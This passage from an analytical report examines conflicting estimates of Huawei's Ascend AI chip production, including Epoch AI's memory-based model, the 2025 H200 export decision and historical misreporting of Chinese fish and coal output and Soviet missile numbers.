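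In both versions, Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. The company could hardly have told the two audiences different stories for long. 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), a Chinese report published two days after the English summary, seems to be a translation of it, since it leaves the word "infrastructure" in English. Talks to employees are not private either. Zhou's *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (2026) summarises a senior executive's meeting with new graduates, who heard that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. The account had been released on Huawei's own online forum. Huawei's situation is therefore close to the public case in Farrell and Gibbons' model.

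### Roadmap promises and deliveries

The 2025 roadmap is specific enough to check against what had happened by autumn 2026.

| Promise in September 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 | In mass production that quarter, but still in limited supply in September |
| Ascend 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026 | In testing, with volume supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 |
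| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips, in the fourth quarter of 2026 | On display, with a large cluster in deployment and testing |
| Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Now two chips, due in the first and third quarters of 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with up to 15,488 chips, in the fourth quarter of 2027 | In testing; Huawei has also announced a version with up to 4,096 chips |
| Ascend 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028 | No change |

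Huawei met the first deadline on its roadmap, for the 950PR. That date had passed by September 2026, and Epoch AI says the chip entered mass production on time. This gives the roadmap some credibility, but one chip is limited evidence, and the 950PR was the easiest of the four chips on it to deliver because it seems to need no scarce HBM.

It is harder to judge whether the 950DT is on schedule. Xu had promised that it would be "available" in the fourth quarter, and a year later he said volume supply would come at the end of the year or early in the next. Both statements can be true if Huawei delivers a few hundred chips in December. The roadmap gave no quantities, so a small first shipment would meet almost any date on it.

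The same problem affects the deadlines that Huawei brought forward. The training version of the 960 is now due in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps only weeks after the 950DT reaches volume supply, although Xu originally planned a new generation each year. Customers would have little reason to order many 950DTs if a chip with twice the performance were about to arrive in similar numbers. Either the 950DT will have a very short life, or the early 960s will be scarce. Which one happens could depend on memory, because Huawei expects the 960 to have twice as much memory as the 950.

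Announcements of complete systems also need careful reading. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* that Huawei would publicly display the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the first time in July 2026, several months before customers could expect it in quantity. In September Huawei (2026) said it had "launched" the Atlas 960E, a SuperPoD with up to 4,096 processors, although the first 960 chips were not due until the following year. The 960E is about a quarter of the size of the machine Xu had described in 2025. Huawei may not have given up on the larger machine, since Shilov's headline that month still referred to clusters of 15,488 chips.

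## Outside estimates of Huawei's output, and who gains from them

Huawei publishes no yearly total for Ascend chips, so officials, competitors and analysts make their own estimates. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

The lowest figure came from the US Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). A week later Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress the same number for Huawei's Ascend chips alone, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported.

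The highest figure came from Nvidia. In 2025, while lobbying to sell more advanced chips in China, the company gave the US government a report on Huawei's production. The Wire China later reviewed the report and found that Nvidia had done no new modelling and had taken its numbers from think tanks, consultants and banks.

| Year | Who, and when | Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
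| 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 (The Wire China) | 200,000–450,000 | Chips sold | Other people's estimates |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Chips shipped, mostly 910Bs | Model of dies and memory |
| 2025 | Commerce Department, June 2025 (Bloomberg Law) | 200,000 | Ascend chips Huawei could make | Testimony |
| 2025 | Wall Street Journal, 2025 (TrendForce) | Over 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs delivered | Press report |
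| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 (McGuire) | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips | Unnamed sources |
| 2025 | Nvidia, 2025 (The Wire China) | 1 million | Chips sold | Other people's estimates |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Chips shipped, including 653,000 910Cs | Model of dies and memory |
| 2025 | McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs | Median and high scenarios |
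| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Chips produced | Model |
| 2026 | Nvidia, 2025 (The Wire China) | Over 700,000 | All 910Cs made by SMIC up to the end of 2026 | Other people's estimates |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese memory | Model of memory supply |
| 2026 | Estimates before US officials, December 2025 (House Select Committee on China) | "A few million" | 910C production capacity | Press report |
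| 2026 | McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million or 2 million | AI chips | Median and high scenarios |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million | Chips Huawei expects to ship | Press report |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips produced | Model of memory supply |

None of these figures comes from a count, and most are forecasts. Several newer forecasts give only market shares. Deng (June 2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon would probably gain a much larger share of China's AI server market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* repeated a bolder forecast. Such shares are a poor guide to output because they also rise when Nvidia sells less, and they may leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026),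 in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing dies with finished chips. Nvidia's report cited a Reuters story that Huawei had stockpiled 2 to 3 million AI chips made by TSMC. The House Select Committee on China, which opposed Nvidia's sales, also gave a figure of nearly 3 million chips. Both were probably describing the 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues had counted. Those dies would make 2.9 million of the older 910B, which has one die, but only 1.45 million of the 910C, which has two.

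Patel and colleagues did not always make clear whether they were counting dies or finished chips. They expected SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though not all of them would get memory. Each 910C contains two dies, so if the figures count dies, they are enough for about 1 million finished chips. If they count finished chips, SMIC would have needed about 2.5 million dies.

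McGuire took them to be dies, and added that the same firm expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But the firm's forecast for 2025 was 805,000, and its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026. As a result, McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although at least two sources had already published that figure. The main argument still holds, because McGuire also calculated Huawei's computing power using 800,000 chips and got only about 5% of Nvidia's.

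Estimates also differ in whether they count chips Huawei shipped or chips China could make without foreign parts. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on a TechInsights teardown of the 910C, which the House Select Committee on China cited in a letter that December. TechInsights found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Shipments of the 910C therefore overstated what Chinese plants could produce. But a teardown covers only the chips opened, so it cannot show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts.

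That share could have been very high. The shipments that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025 would have contained between 2 and 2.2 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, Huawei would have needed no more than about 2.8 million, which is fewer than it got from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC supplied some of the dies, while McGuire raises the possibility that it supplied few or none. The shipment totals are compatible with almost any level of Ascend production at SMIC up to the end of 2025.

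The House committee and McGuire both took Huawei's plans to follow the 910C with less powerful chips as further evidence of weakness. The plans are reasonable evidence that SMIC had trouble making large dies, but they reveal little about quantity, since smaller dies yield better.

Forecasts of SMIC's output depend on its yield and on how much capacity it gives to Ascend, and outsiders have to guess at both. Patel and colleagues called their yield assumption conservative and calculated that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million dies. An estimate based only on SMIC would also miss production from the plants Huawei is building itself. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024 and cited reports that these plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

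Estimates for 2026 differ mostly because of disagreement about memory supply. The US announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that Chinese companies obtained 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025, which would leave Huawei with whatever Chinese memory makers could supply. Epoch AI thinks some of it lasted into 2026.

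### Epoch AI's figure for 2026, step by step

Epoch AI assumes that memory, not processor dies, limits how many chips Huawei can finish. It therefore estimates how many chips each source of memory could support and adds them up.

1. **Memory other than HBM.** The Ascend 950PR seems to use this slower memory. Epoch AI takes its figure of 750,000 chips from a press report of Huawei's plans, and judges that CXMT could supply enough memory for them.

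2. **The foreign stockpile.** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.08 million stacks. If packaging succeeds 80% of the time, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them and had 2.8 million left:

   2.8 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip × 80% = 280,000 chips

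3. **Memory smuggled in 2025.** Epoch AI assumes that this went into 910Cs that year and saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026. The total for the 910C is then 430,000.

4. **Chinese HBM.** CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI gives Huawei 75% of this output, plus everything from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's production. It allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so the chips of 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making much less. The result is 240,000 of the 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM.

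5. **Memory smuggled in 2026.** This adds 80,000 more 950DTs.

The total is 1.5 million chips. In H100-equivalents, a 950 comes to about 0.51, and the published total implies about 0.79 for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
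| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's by this estimate, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of Huawei's total but provide 43% of its computing power. Huawei could not repeat most of that production once the stockpile was gone.

The estimate of 280,000 chips from the stockpile is particularly sensitive to its assumptions because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, the estimate rises to 410,000, and if it got 70%, it falls to 150,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect. The timing assumptions for Chinese HBM matter even more. Epoch AI says they cut this part of the estimate to a quarter, so without them the estimate would be 960,000 950DTs and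 about 2.2 million chips in all.

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly sent HBM to China, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that this route was closed, though they allowed that others might exist. Without any smuggled memory in either year, the total would fall to 1.27 million.

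Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR. If Huawei was too optimistic about that chip, or wanted outsiders to be, both figures would be too high.

The calculation also shows why Patel and colleagues forecast so much less for the same year. They expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects it to support 240,000 950DTs, each of which needs somewhat less memory. Almost all the remaining gap comes from the 950PR and the leftover stockpile. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models.

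### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there. Nvidia had warned the government that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growth gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's production and sales would rise sharply if Nvidia stayed out of China. The Wire China attributes the decision to this pitch and to personal diplomacy by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

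The next day Bloomberg reported that Huawei's progress had prompted the change. According to the House Select Committee on China, the article said that officials had considered both the performance of Huawei's 384-chip machine and estimates that the company's capacity to make 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

That number is plausible for dies but not for finished chips. Patel and colleagues forecast over 5 million 910Cs only if Huawei had memory for every die, while Epoch AI estimates 430,000. Even 3 million 910Cs would have been about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output for the year.

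On 12 December John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote to Lutnick to dispute the evidence. He argued that total computing power mattered more than the performance of one large machine, and that China might be unable to make the 910C in quantity, or at all, without TSMC. He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the analysis behind the decision. McGuire objected that the sales would help China far more than Huawei could. If Nvidia sold 3 million H200s there in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 3 million of them would provide more than three times the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

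The decision is the clearest example of a loosening response, but only moderate evidence that high output figures cause loosening. The account of what officials focused on comes from an unnamed person, and the administration had other reasons to approve sales. Patel and colleagues recall that Lutnick had justified an earlier resumption of Nvidia's sales as necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare-earth magnets. Officials may have already wanted to allow H200 sales and used the forecasts to justify doing so.

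The forecasts that helped Nvidia also came from outside Huawei. Huawei had given no production total, and its founder had said that Americans were exaggerating its achievements. A sanctioned producer may therefore get looser controls without claiming high output itself, if a foreign company that wants to sell to the producer's customers makes that claim instead.

The decision has hurt Huawei less than it might have. The Wire China reported in mid-2026 that the Chinese government was still keeping Nvidia out of the market. If Huawei can count on that protection, it has less reason to worry that a high output figure will bring back its strongest competitor.

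### Reports that led to tighter controls

Washington has reacted very differently to news about where Huawei got its parts. After the TSMC dies came to light, the Commerce Department pursued TSMC, which faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report cited in Moolenaar's letter. Patel and colleagues say they told the authorities about CoAsia and Faraday in January 2025 and later published their findings, and they believe this stopped the shipments. They have an obvious interest in taking credit, but the two distributors' revenue did return to normal.

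In these cases the news identified a company that Washington could put pressure on, whereas the forecast of "a few million" chips gave officials only a total, with no target for action. This fits the earlier argument that a producer should guard a supplier's name more closely than its own achievements. But signs of general progress can also prompt calls for restrictions. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen called for curbs on chipmaking tools because China seemed to be making breakthroughs.

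Controls can also tighten for reasons unrelated to Huawei's output. In November 2026, for example, a Chinese producer would have gained nothing by understating its output. That month a scandal at Nvidia renewed support in Congress for at least four bills, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). They include the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and bills that would give Congress more power over chip exports, require companies to track the location of advanced chips and restrict Chinese use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

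### The estimators' interests

Nvidia gains if Washington believes that Huawei is strong, because the controls then seem to reduce American companies' sales without holding China back. Yet Nvidia's estimates of Huawei's output are not extreme. Its highest figure for 2024 is below that of Patel and colleagues, and its figure for 2025 is about a quarter above theirs. Nvidia exaggerated in concluding that Huawei could satisfy global demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia itself sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, so 1 million much weaker Huawei chips could hardly have been enough.

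Critics quoted by The Wire China focused on this point. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist who supports the controls, said that chip counts could not be compared directly when the chips differed so much. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, compared the stockpile of 2 to 3 million with the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents that the United States would produce in 2025 and 2026. He also asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips at home.

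Nvidia declined to comment on its report. Its spokesperson said that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact", as shown by leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware, and that the company puts national security before commercial opportunity. Such models show that the hardware is usable, but not how much of it Huawei makes. Epoch AI recounts, however, that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

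The scandal of November 2026 brought more scrutiny of what Nvidia had told Washington. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, would take over temporarily. Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026) reported that the board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November. President Trump had called for the reinstatement. He said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export-control compliance. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) reported that Congress was going ahead with hearings.

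American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Grunewald points out that Huang had spent years insisting that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling while lobbying for more sales to China. Nvidia thus had a commercial interest in people believing that Huawei made many chips and that few of Nvidia's own were reaching China illegally. This does not show that Nvidia's figures for Huawei were wrong, particularly as it had copied them from others.

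The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so a low estimate of Huawei's output makes the department's work look successful. Lutnick and Kessler gave their figure of 200,000 when lawmakers were worried that China was gaining ground. But Kessler also said that China was catching up quickly and warned Americans against a false sense of security. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low. The figure might be more accurate for chips made entirely from Chinese parts, but Kessler reportedly described what Huawei could make, without that restriction.

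Supporters of controls can use either a high or a low estimate to make their case. McGuire, a former official who helped design the chip controls, uses Huawei's low output to argue that they work. Others cite China's growing capacity to argue that the controls need to be stricter. Patel and colleagues make both arguments, because they forecast that SMIC will have plenty of dies and that only a shortage of memory will hold Huawei back. Their firm also sells its research by subscription, which gives it a reason to publish striking findings, though not necessarily high or low estimates.

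Epoch AI doesn't sell chips or have export controls to defend, and it publishes its model and assumptions so that others can change them. But it takes CXMT's wafer numbers from the firm that employs Patel and colleagues, and it starts from the same total of 13 million stacks. Nvidia's report also cited that firm. Several estimates agree on about 800,000 chips for 2025, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because an error in that firm's work could have spread to the other estimates.

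## Past cases of inflated and hidden output

Nobody can yet check estimates of Ascend output against a true count. Censuses, satellites and, in Iraq's case, an invasion eventually produced better figures for Chinese fish and coal, Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons. In each case somebody had a reason to misstate the quantity, and outsiders took from four to more than ten years to find out roughly how far off it was.

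### Fish catches and promotions

China's reported sea catch grew at an almost constant rate from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Watson, Pang and Pauly argued in *The Marine Fisheries of China* (2001) that much of this growth was not real. The local officials who compiled the figures won promotion by reporting growth. In Daishan, a coastal county in Zhejiang province, villages competed from 1985 to 1999 for the title of "Ten Thousand Tonnes Village", and townships competed to have the most such villages.

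Each village, county and province could add a little to its total before reporting it to the level above, and the national sum would then show smooth growth without anyone organising the exaggeration.

Fishing records cast doubt on the reported growth in China's catch. From the early 1980s, fishing effort rose two- to sixfold in the country's main fishing grounds, yet the official catch per unit of effort hardly changed, although it had fallen steeply in the 1960s and 1970s. In the South China Sea, the official catch per kilowatt of engine power even rose, from 690 kilograms in 1981 to 1,060 in the late 1990s. Two officials from the regional fisheries bureau compared this with records for a group of trawlers from the city of Dongguan, whose catch per kilowatt fell from 792 kilograms in 1986 to 369 in 1998. They concluded that the published catches were 30–40% too high.

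Watson and Pauly published a broader estimate in *Nature* in November 2001. They used catches in similar waters elsewhere to predict what China should have caught. For 1999 their model gave 5.5 million tonnes, while China had reported 10.1 million, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. China catches so much fish that the correction reversed the world trend. According to Associated Press' *China disputes claim it overreports fish catch* (2001), the global catch had appeared to rise by 700 million pounds (about 320,000 tonnes) a year but had actually fallen by 800 million pounds (about 360,000 tonnes) a year.

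The head of China's fisheries bureau, Yang Jian, replied that the figures were "basically correct". He said that foreign sampling methods might not suit a country that eats so much jellyfish and crab, and that fishing was too small a part of the economy for officials to gain by exaggerating. Associated Press pointed out that a month earlier, a spokesman for his ministry had said that local officials' promotions depended on rising catches until about 1999.

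By then, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles the world's fishery statistics, had been raising the problem with Beijing for about six years. It described "strong denial and political opposition" from the agriculture ministry and admitted that it had not persuaded China to correct anything.

In 2008, China corrected its reported marine catch for 2006 downward by 13.3%, according to FAO's *Trends in fisheries and aquaculture*. The correction was based on China's 2006 agricultural census, the first to include questions about fishing. GreenFacts puts the reduction at more than 2 million tonnes for all wild-caught fish and another 3 million tonnes for farmed fish.

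The census showed that China had overstated its catch, but not by how much. Watson and Pauly's estimate for 1999 implies cutting the reported catch by about 46%, more than three times the reduction China conceded for 2006. The years differ, and their model needed many assumptions about how much Chinese waters could produce, so neither number is a true count. Someone who knew in 1999 exactly how officials earned promotion could have predicted that the reported catch was too high, but could not have narrowed the real catch beyond a range of about 5.5 million to nearly 9 million tonnes.

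People also disagree about the damage. Watson and Pauly argued that the false trend had encouraged bad investments and hidden the decline of the world's fisheries. FAO replied in *Fishery Statistics* that it judged fish stocks mainly from direct surveys, had warned of overfishing for years, and had already begun to show China separately in its analyses. It also objected that leaving out Peru's huge and erratic anchovy catch had made Watson and Pauly's decline look steeper. But it conceded that a visible fall in the world catch would have sent governments a stronger message.

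Beijing had meanwhile announced a "zero growth" policy, under which catches must not exceed the 1998 level, and the reported catch promptly levelled off. Watson and colleagues thought the flat figures about as implausible as the earlier growth, but they approved of the policy because it left officials with no reason to invent growth.

China may have made the opposite error with its fishing fleet abroad, understating the catch. In *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century*, Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues estimated that the fleet caught 4.6 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2011, with a likely range of 3.4 to 6.1 million. China reported an average of 368,000 tonnes a year to FAO, less than a tenth as much. The researchers collected more than 500 reports of Chinese vessels in foreign waters, asked groups of at least ten colleagues to judge how many boats fished in each country's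 waters, and multiplied those numbers by a typical catch per boat. They believed that secrecy about where the fleet fished, and under what agreements, kept these catches out of the statistics.

That estimate depends heavily on the groups' guesses about boats, and FAO staff disputed its size. ICSF, a support group for fishworkers, reported that one of them, Grainger, accepted that the official total was too low, partly because some boats sold their fish directly to African countries. According to a later ICSF account, China has since reported about 2.2 million tonnes of distant-water catch. China gave details for less than half of this, so FAO entered 1.2 million tonnes as unidentified fish from the north-west Pacific, which means some of the missing catch was already in the database under the wrong ocean.

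### Coal from mines that had officially closed

Coal officials had the opposite incentive to fisheries officials. China's coal output reached a record 1.374 billion tonnes in 1996, and small township mines dug 45% of it, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2001). Because there was more coal than buyers wanted and the small mines were dangerous and dirty, Beijing ordered mass closures and capped national production. The government said that by the end of 2000 it had shut 46,000 of the 74,000 mines operating in 1997.

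Many coal mines that had officially closed kept operating or soon reopened, but they could not report their output. China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* explains that local governments wanted the tax revenue, so they ignored the cap and reported less coal than their districts produced and used.

The official figures for 2000 have since changed twice. The table gives them in millions of tonnes, from successive editions of the *Coal Balance Sheet* published by the National Bureau of Statistics of China.

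| Edition | Output in 1995 | Output in 2000 | Consumption in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With data up to 2000 | 1,361 | 998 | 1,245 |
| With data up to 2005 | 1,361 | 1,299 | 1,320 |
| With data up to 2010 | 1,361 | 1,384 | 1,411 |

According to the first edition of the official statistics, China's coal output fell by 27% between 1995 and 2000. According to the last edition, which the National Bureau of Statistics of China published about a decade later, it rose by 2%. The original figure for 2000 had left out 386 million tonnes, more than a quarter of the coal that China mined that year.

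Careful readers noticed at the time, because the published numbers did not add up. Sinton (2001), in *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics*, found that China had apparently burned 370 million tonnes more coal than it mined in 1999 and 2000 together. Imports and stockpiles could not explain the gap, since China was a net exporter and the coal taken from stockpiles roughly matched the coal sold abroad. Sinton roughly estimated that if half of the closed mines had reopened, and each dug the 8,000 tonnes a year typical of a small mine, they would have produced about 183 million tonnes a year, almost exactly the annual gap.

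The match was misleading because the consumption figure was also too low. The bureau later raised it by 13%, and the hidden output for 2000 was about twice Sinton's illustrative figure. Two Chinese energy researchers, Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua, came closer with an estimate of 260 million tonnes for that year, but this was still well short. All of them had correctly identified the sources of the error and its direction.

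Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei rests on a similar balance of inputs and outputs. This method can reveal contradictions only between figures from different sources. If the same people understate both inputs and outputs, part of the error cancels out and goes unnoticed.

In *Verification of energy consumption in China*, Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues compared three sets of coal statistics for 1996 to 2003 with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that burning fuel gives off. Officials could not influence these measurements. The national total was far too low to fit them, while the sum of the provinces' own figures barely fit.

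The provinces' figures for coal use were more accurate than the national ones, which complicates the story of local officials deceiving Beijing. Sinton allows that the statistics bureau may instead have had no estimates for nominally closed mines, or may not have been free to publish them. The bureau also had fewer than half a dozen people to compile the whole country's energy statistics, so its own limitations may have contributed as much to the errors as dishonest reporting in the provinces.

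China revised its coal figures again after the 2013 economic census. *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reported that coal consumption between 2000 and 2013 was up to 14% higher than China had previously published, and production up to 7% higher. Unearthed's *How China produced more coal than it thought in 2013* (2015) attributes the undercount again to the secret mines, and also to provinces that were missing Beijing's energy-saving targets around 2010 to 2012 and altered their numbers to appear to meet them.

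Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* puts more weight on steel mills and mines that opened without approval and therefore never reported properly. These businesses may have sent no returns at all, so penalties for false returns would not have affected them. Gujarat's pollution regulator had the same problem with the plants that filed no audit.

The local governments gained tax revenue for several years, but the misreporting caused problems for China's own planners. China Brief recounts that the environment agency based its sulphur dioxide inventory on coal statistics and struggled to defend its acid rain targets when coal seemed to disappear from those statistics. Inflated efficiency gains also put pressure on planners to set unattainable targets. Researchers had to choose between contradicting official data and building the error into their models, and much of the modelling stopped.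 Abroad, Sinton and Fridley (2000), in *Trends in China's Energy Consumption*, tried to determine whether an apparent transformation of the world's second-largest emitter would last, when much of it had not happened.

### One reporting system, errors in both directions

In the late 1990s, local offices in China over-reported fish and meat production to Beijing and under-reported coal production. China cut its meat figure by about 25% after its 1997 agricultural census, and Sinton describes the over-reporting of economic growth as rampant. Applying a standard discount to all Chinese statistics would have made the fish figure more accurate and the coal figure less accurate.

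The cases support interpreting each Chinese figure according to who reports it and what that person stands to gain. Ascend output is harder to interpret this way because its producer may have reasons both to overstate and to understate it, whereas fisheries officials only wanted to overstate their output and mine owners only wanted to understate theirs.

Sinton thought China's figures for oil production were much better than those for coal, because three companies pumped nearly all the oil, and considered the numbers from large state-owned mines fairly accurate. Advanced chip production is similarly concentrated in a handful of plants, which the government follows closely. Beijing is therefore unlikely to lose track of a quarter of SMIC's wafers, as it did with a quarter of its coal. If a declared chip total were false, the cause would more probably be a decision at the top than many small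 falsehoods lower down, and a domestic census would not correct it.

### Soviet missiles from 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in August 1957, and used a version of the same rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite that October. Over the next four years, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used this technical lead to claim a lead in missile numbers that did not exist. In January 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that serial production of intercontinental missiles was under way. That November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not give their range, and the claim may have been loosely true of shorter-range missiles, which the Soviet Union was building in quantity but which could not reach America.

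Khrushchev had good reasons to exaggerate. The United States had far more long-range bombers, as well as bases close to Soviet territory. The R-7 was enormous, expensive and slow to fuel, and Soviet planners preferred to wait for a better missile rather than build many R-7s. Khrushchev could claim a large force without paying for one. The claim might deter an attack, it strengthened his demands over Berlin, and it helped him justify the cut of 1.2 million troops that he announced in January 1960. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could talk of turning out missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

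American intelligence agencies revised their estimates repeatedly.

| Date | Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| 1957–58 | As many as 500 possible by the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | From 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |

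The Soviet Union had four operational R-7 launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia and a couple more at its test range.

Khrushchev's speeches were only one source of the error. The early estimates described what Soviet factories could build if Moscow gave missiles priority, and readers in Washington easily mistook this for a forecast of what the factories would build. Once Khrushchev had announced mass production, it was hard to argue that he had chosen against it. An analyst who assumes that SMIC will use all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips also confuses capacity with output.

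The agencies' estimates also matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and these were the closest to the truth. The Army and Navy had no better view of Soviet launch sites than the Air Force did, so their accuracy does not show that the lowest estimate is always right.

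American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956 and found very little evidence of deployed missiles. But they had covered only part of the country when the flights ended in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The agencies needed another year of missions to see enough of the likely sites, chiefly those near railways, to accept that the expected missiles did not exist. Information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and America, supported this conclusion.

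In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States could retaliate with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the US government knew he had exaggerated Soviet missile strength. Historians often cite the wish to correct the imbalance in nuclear forces quickly as one motive for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

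By then Khrushchev's boasts had helped to cause an American missile build-up, the opposite of what he needed. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower enlarged the missile programme and placed medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that the United States had fallen behind, and within months of taking office he asked for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

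It is uncertain how much the deception contributed to the size of this force. Kennedy's officials settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force had requested, after satellites had disproved the gap. Technology, rivalry between the services and congressional politics would have produced a large force anyway. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the decade, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The false figure did at least spur the early build-up, and the programmes continued after the figure was disproved. If Congress passed export controls in response to an inflated estimate of Chinese chip output, they could likewise remain in force after the estimate was disproved.

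### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

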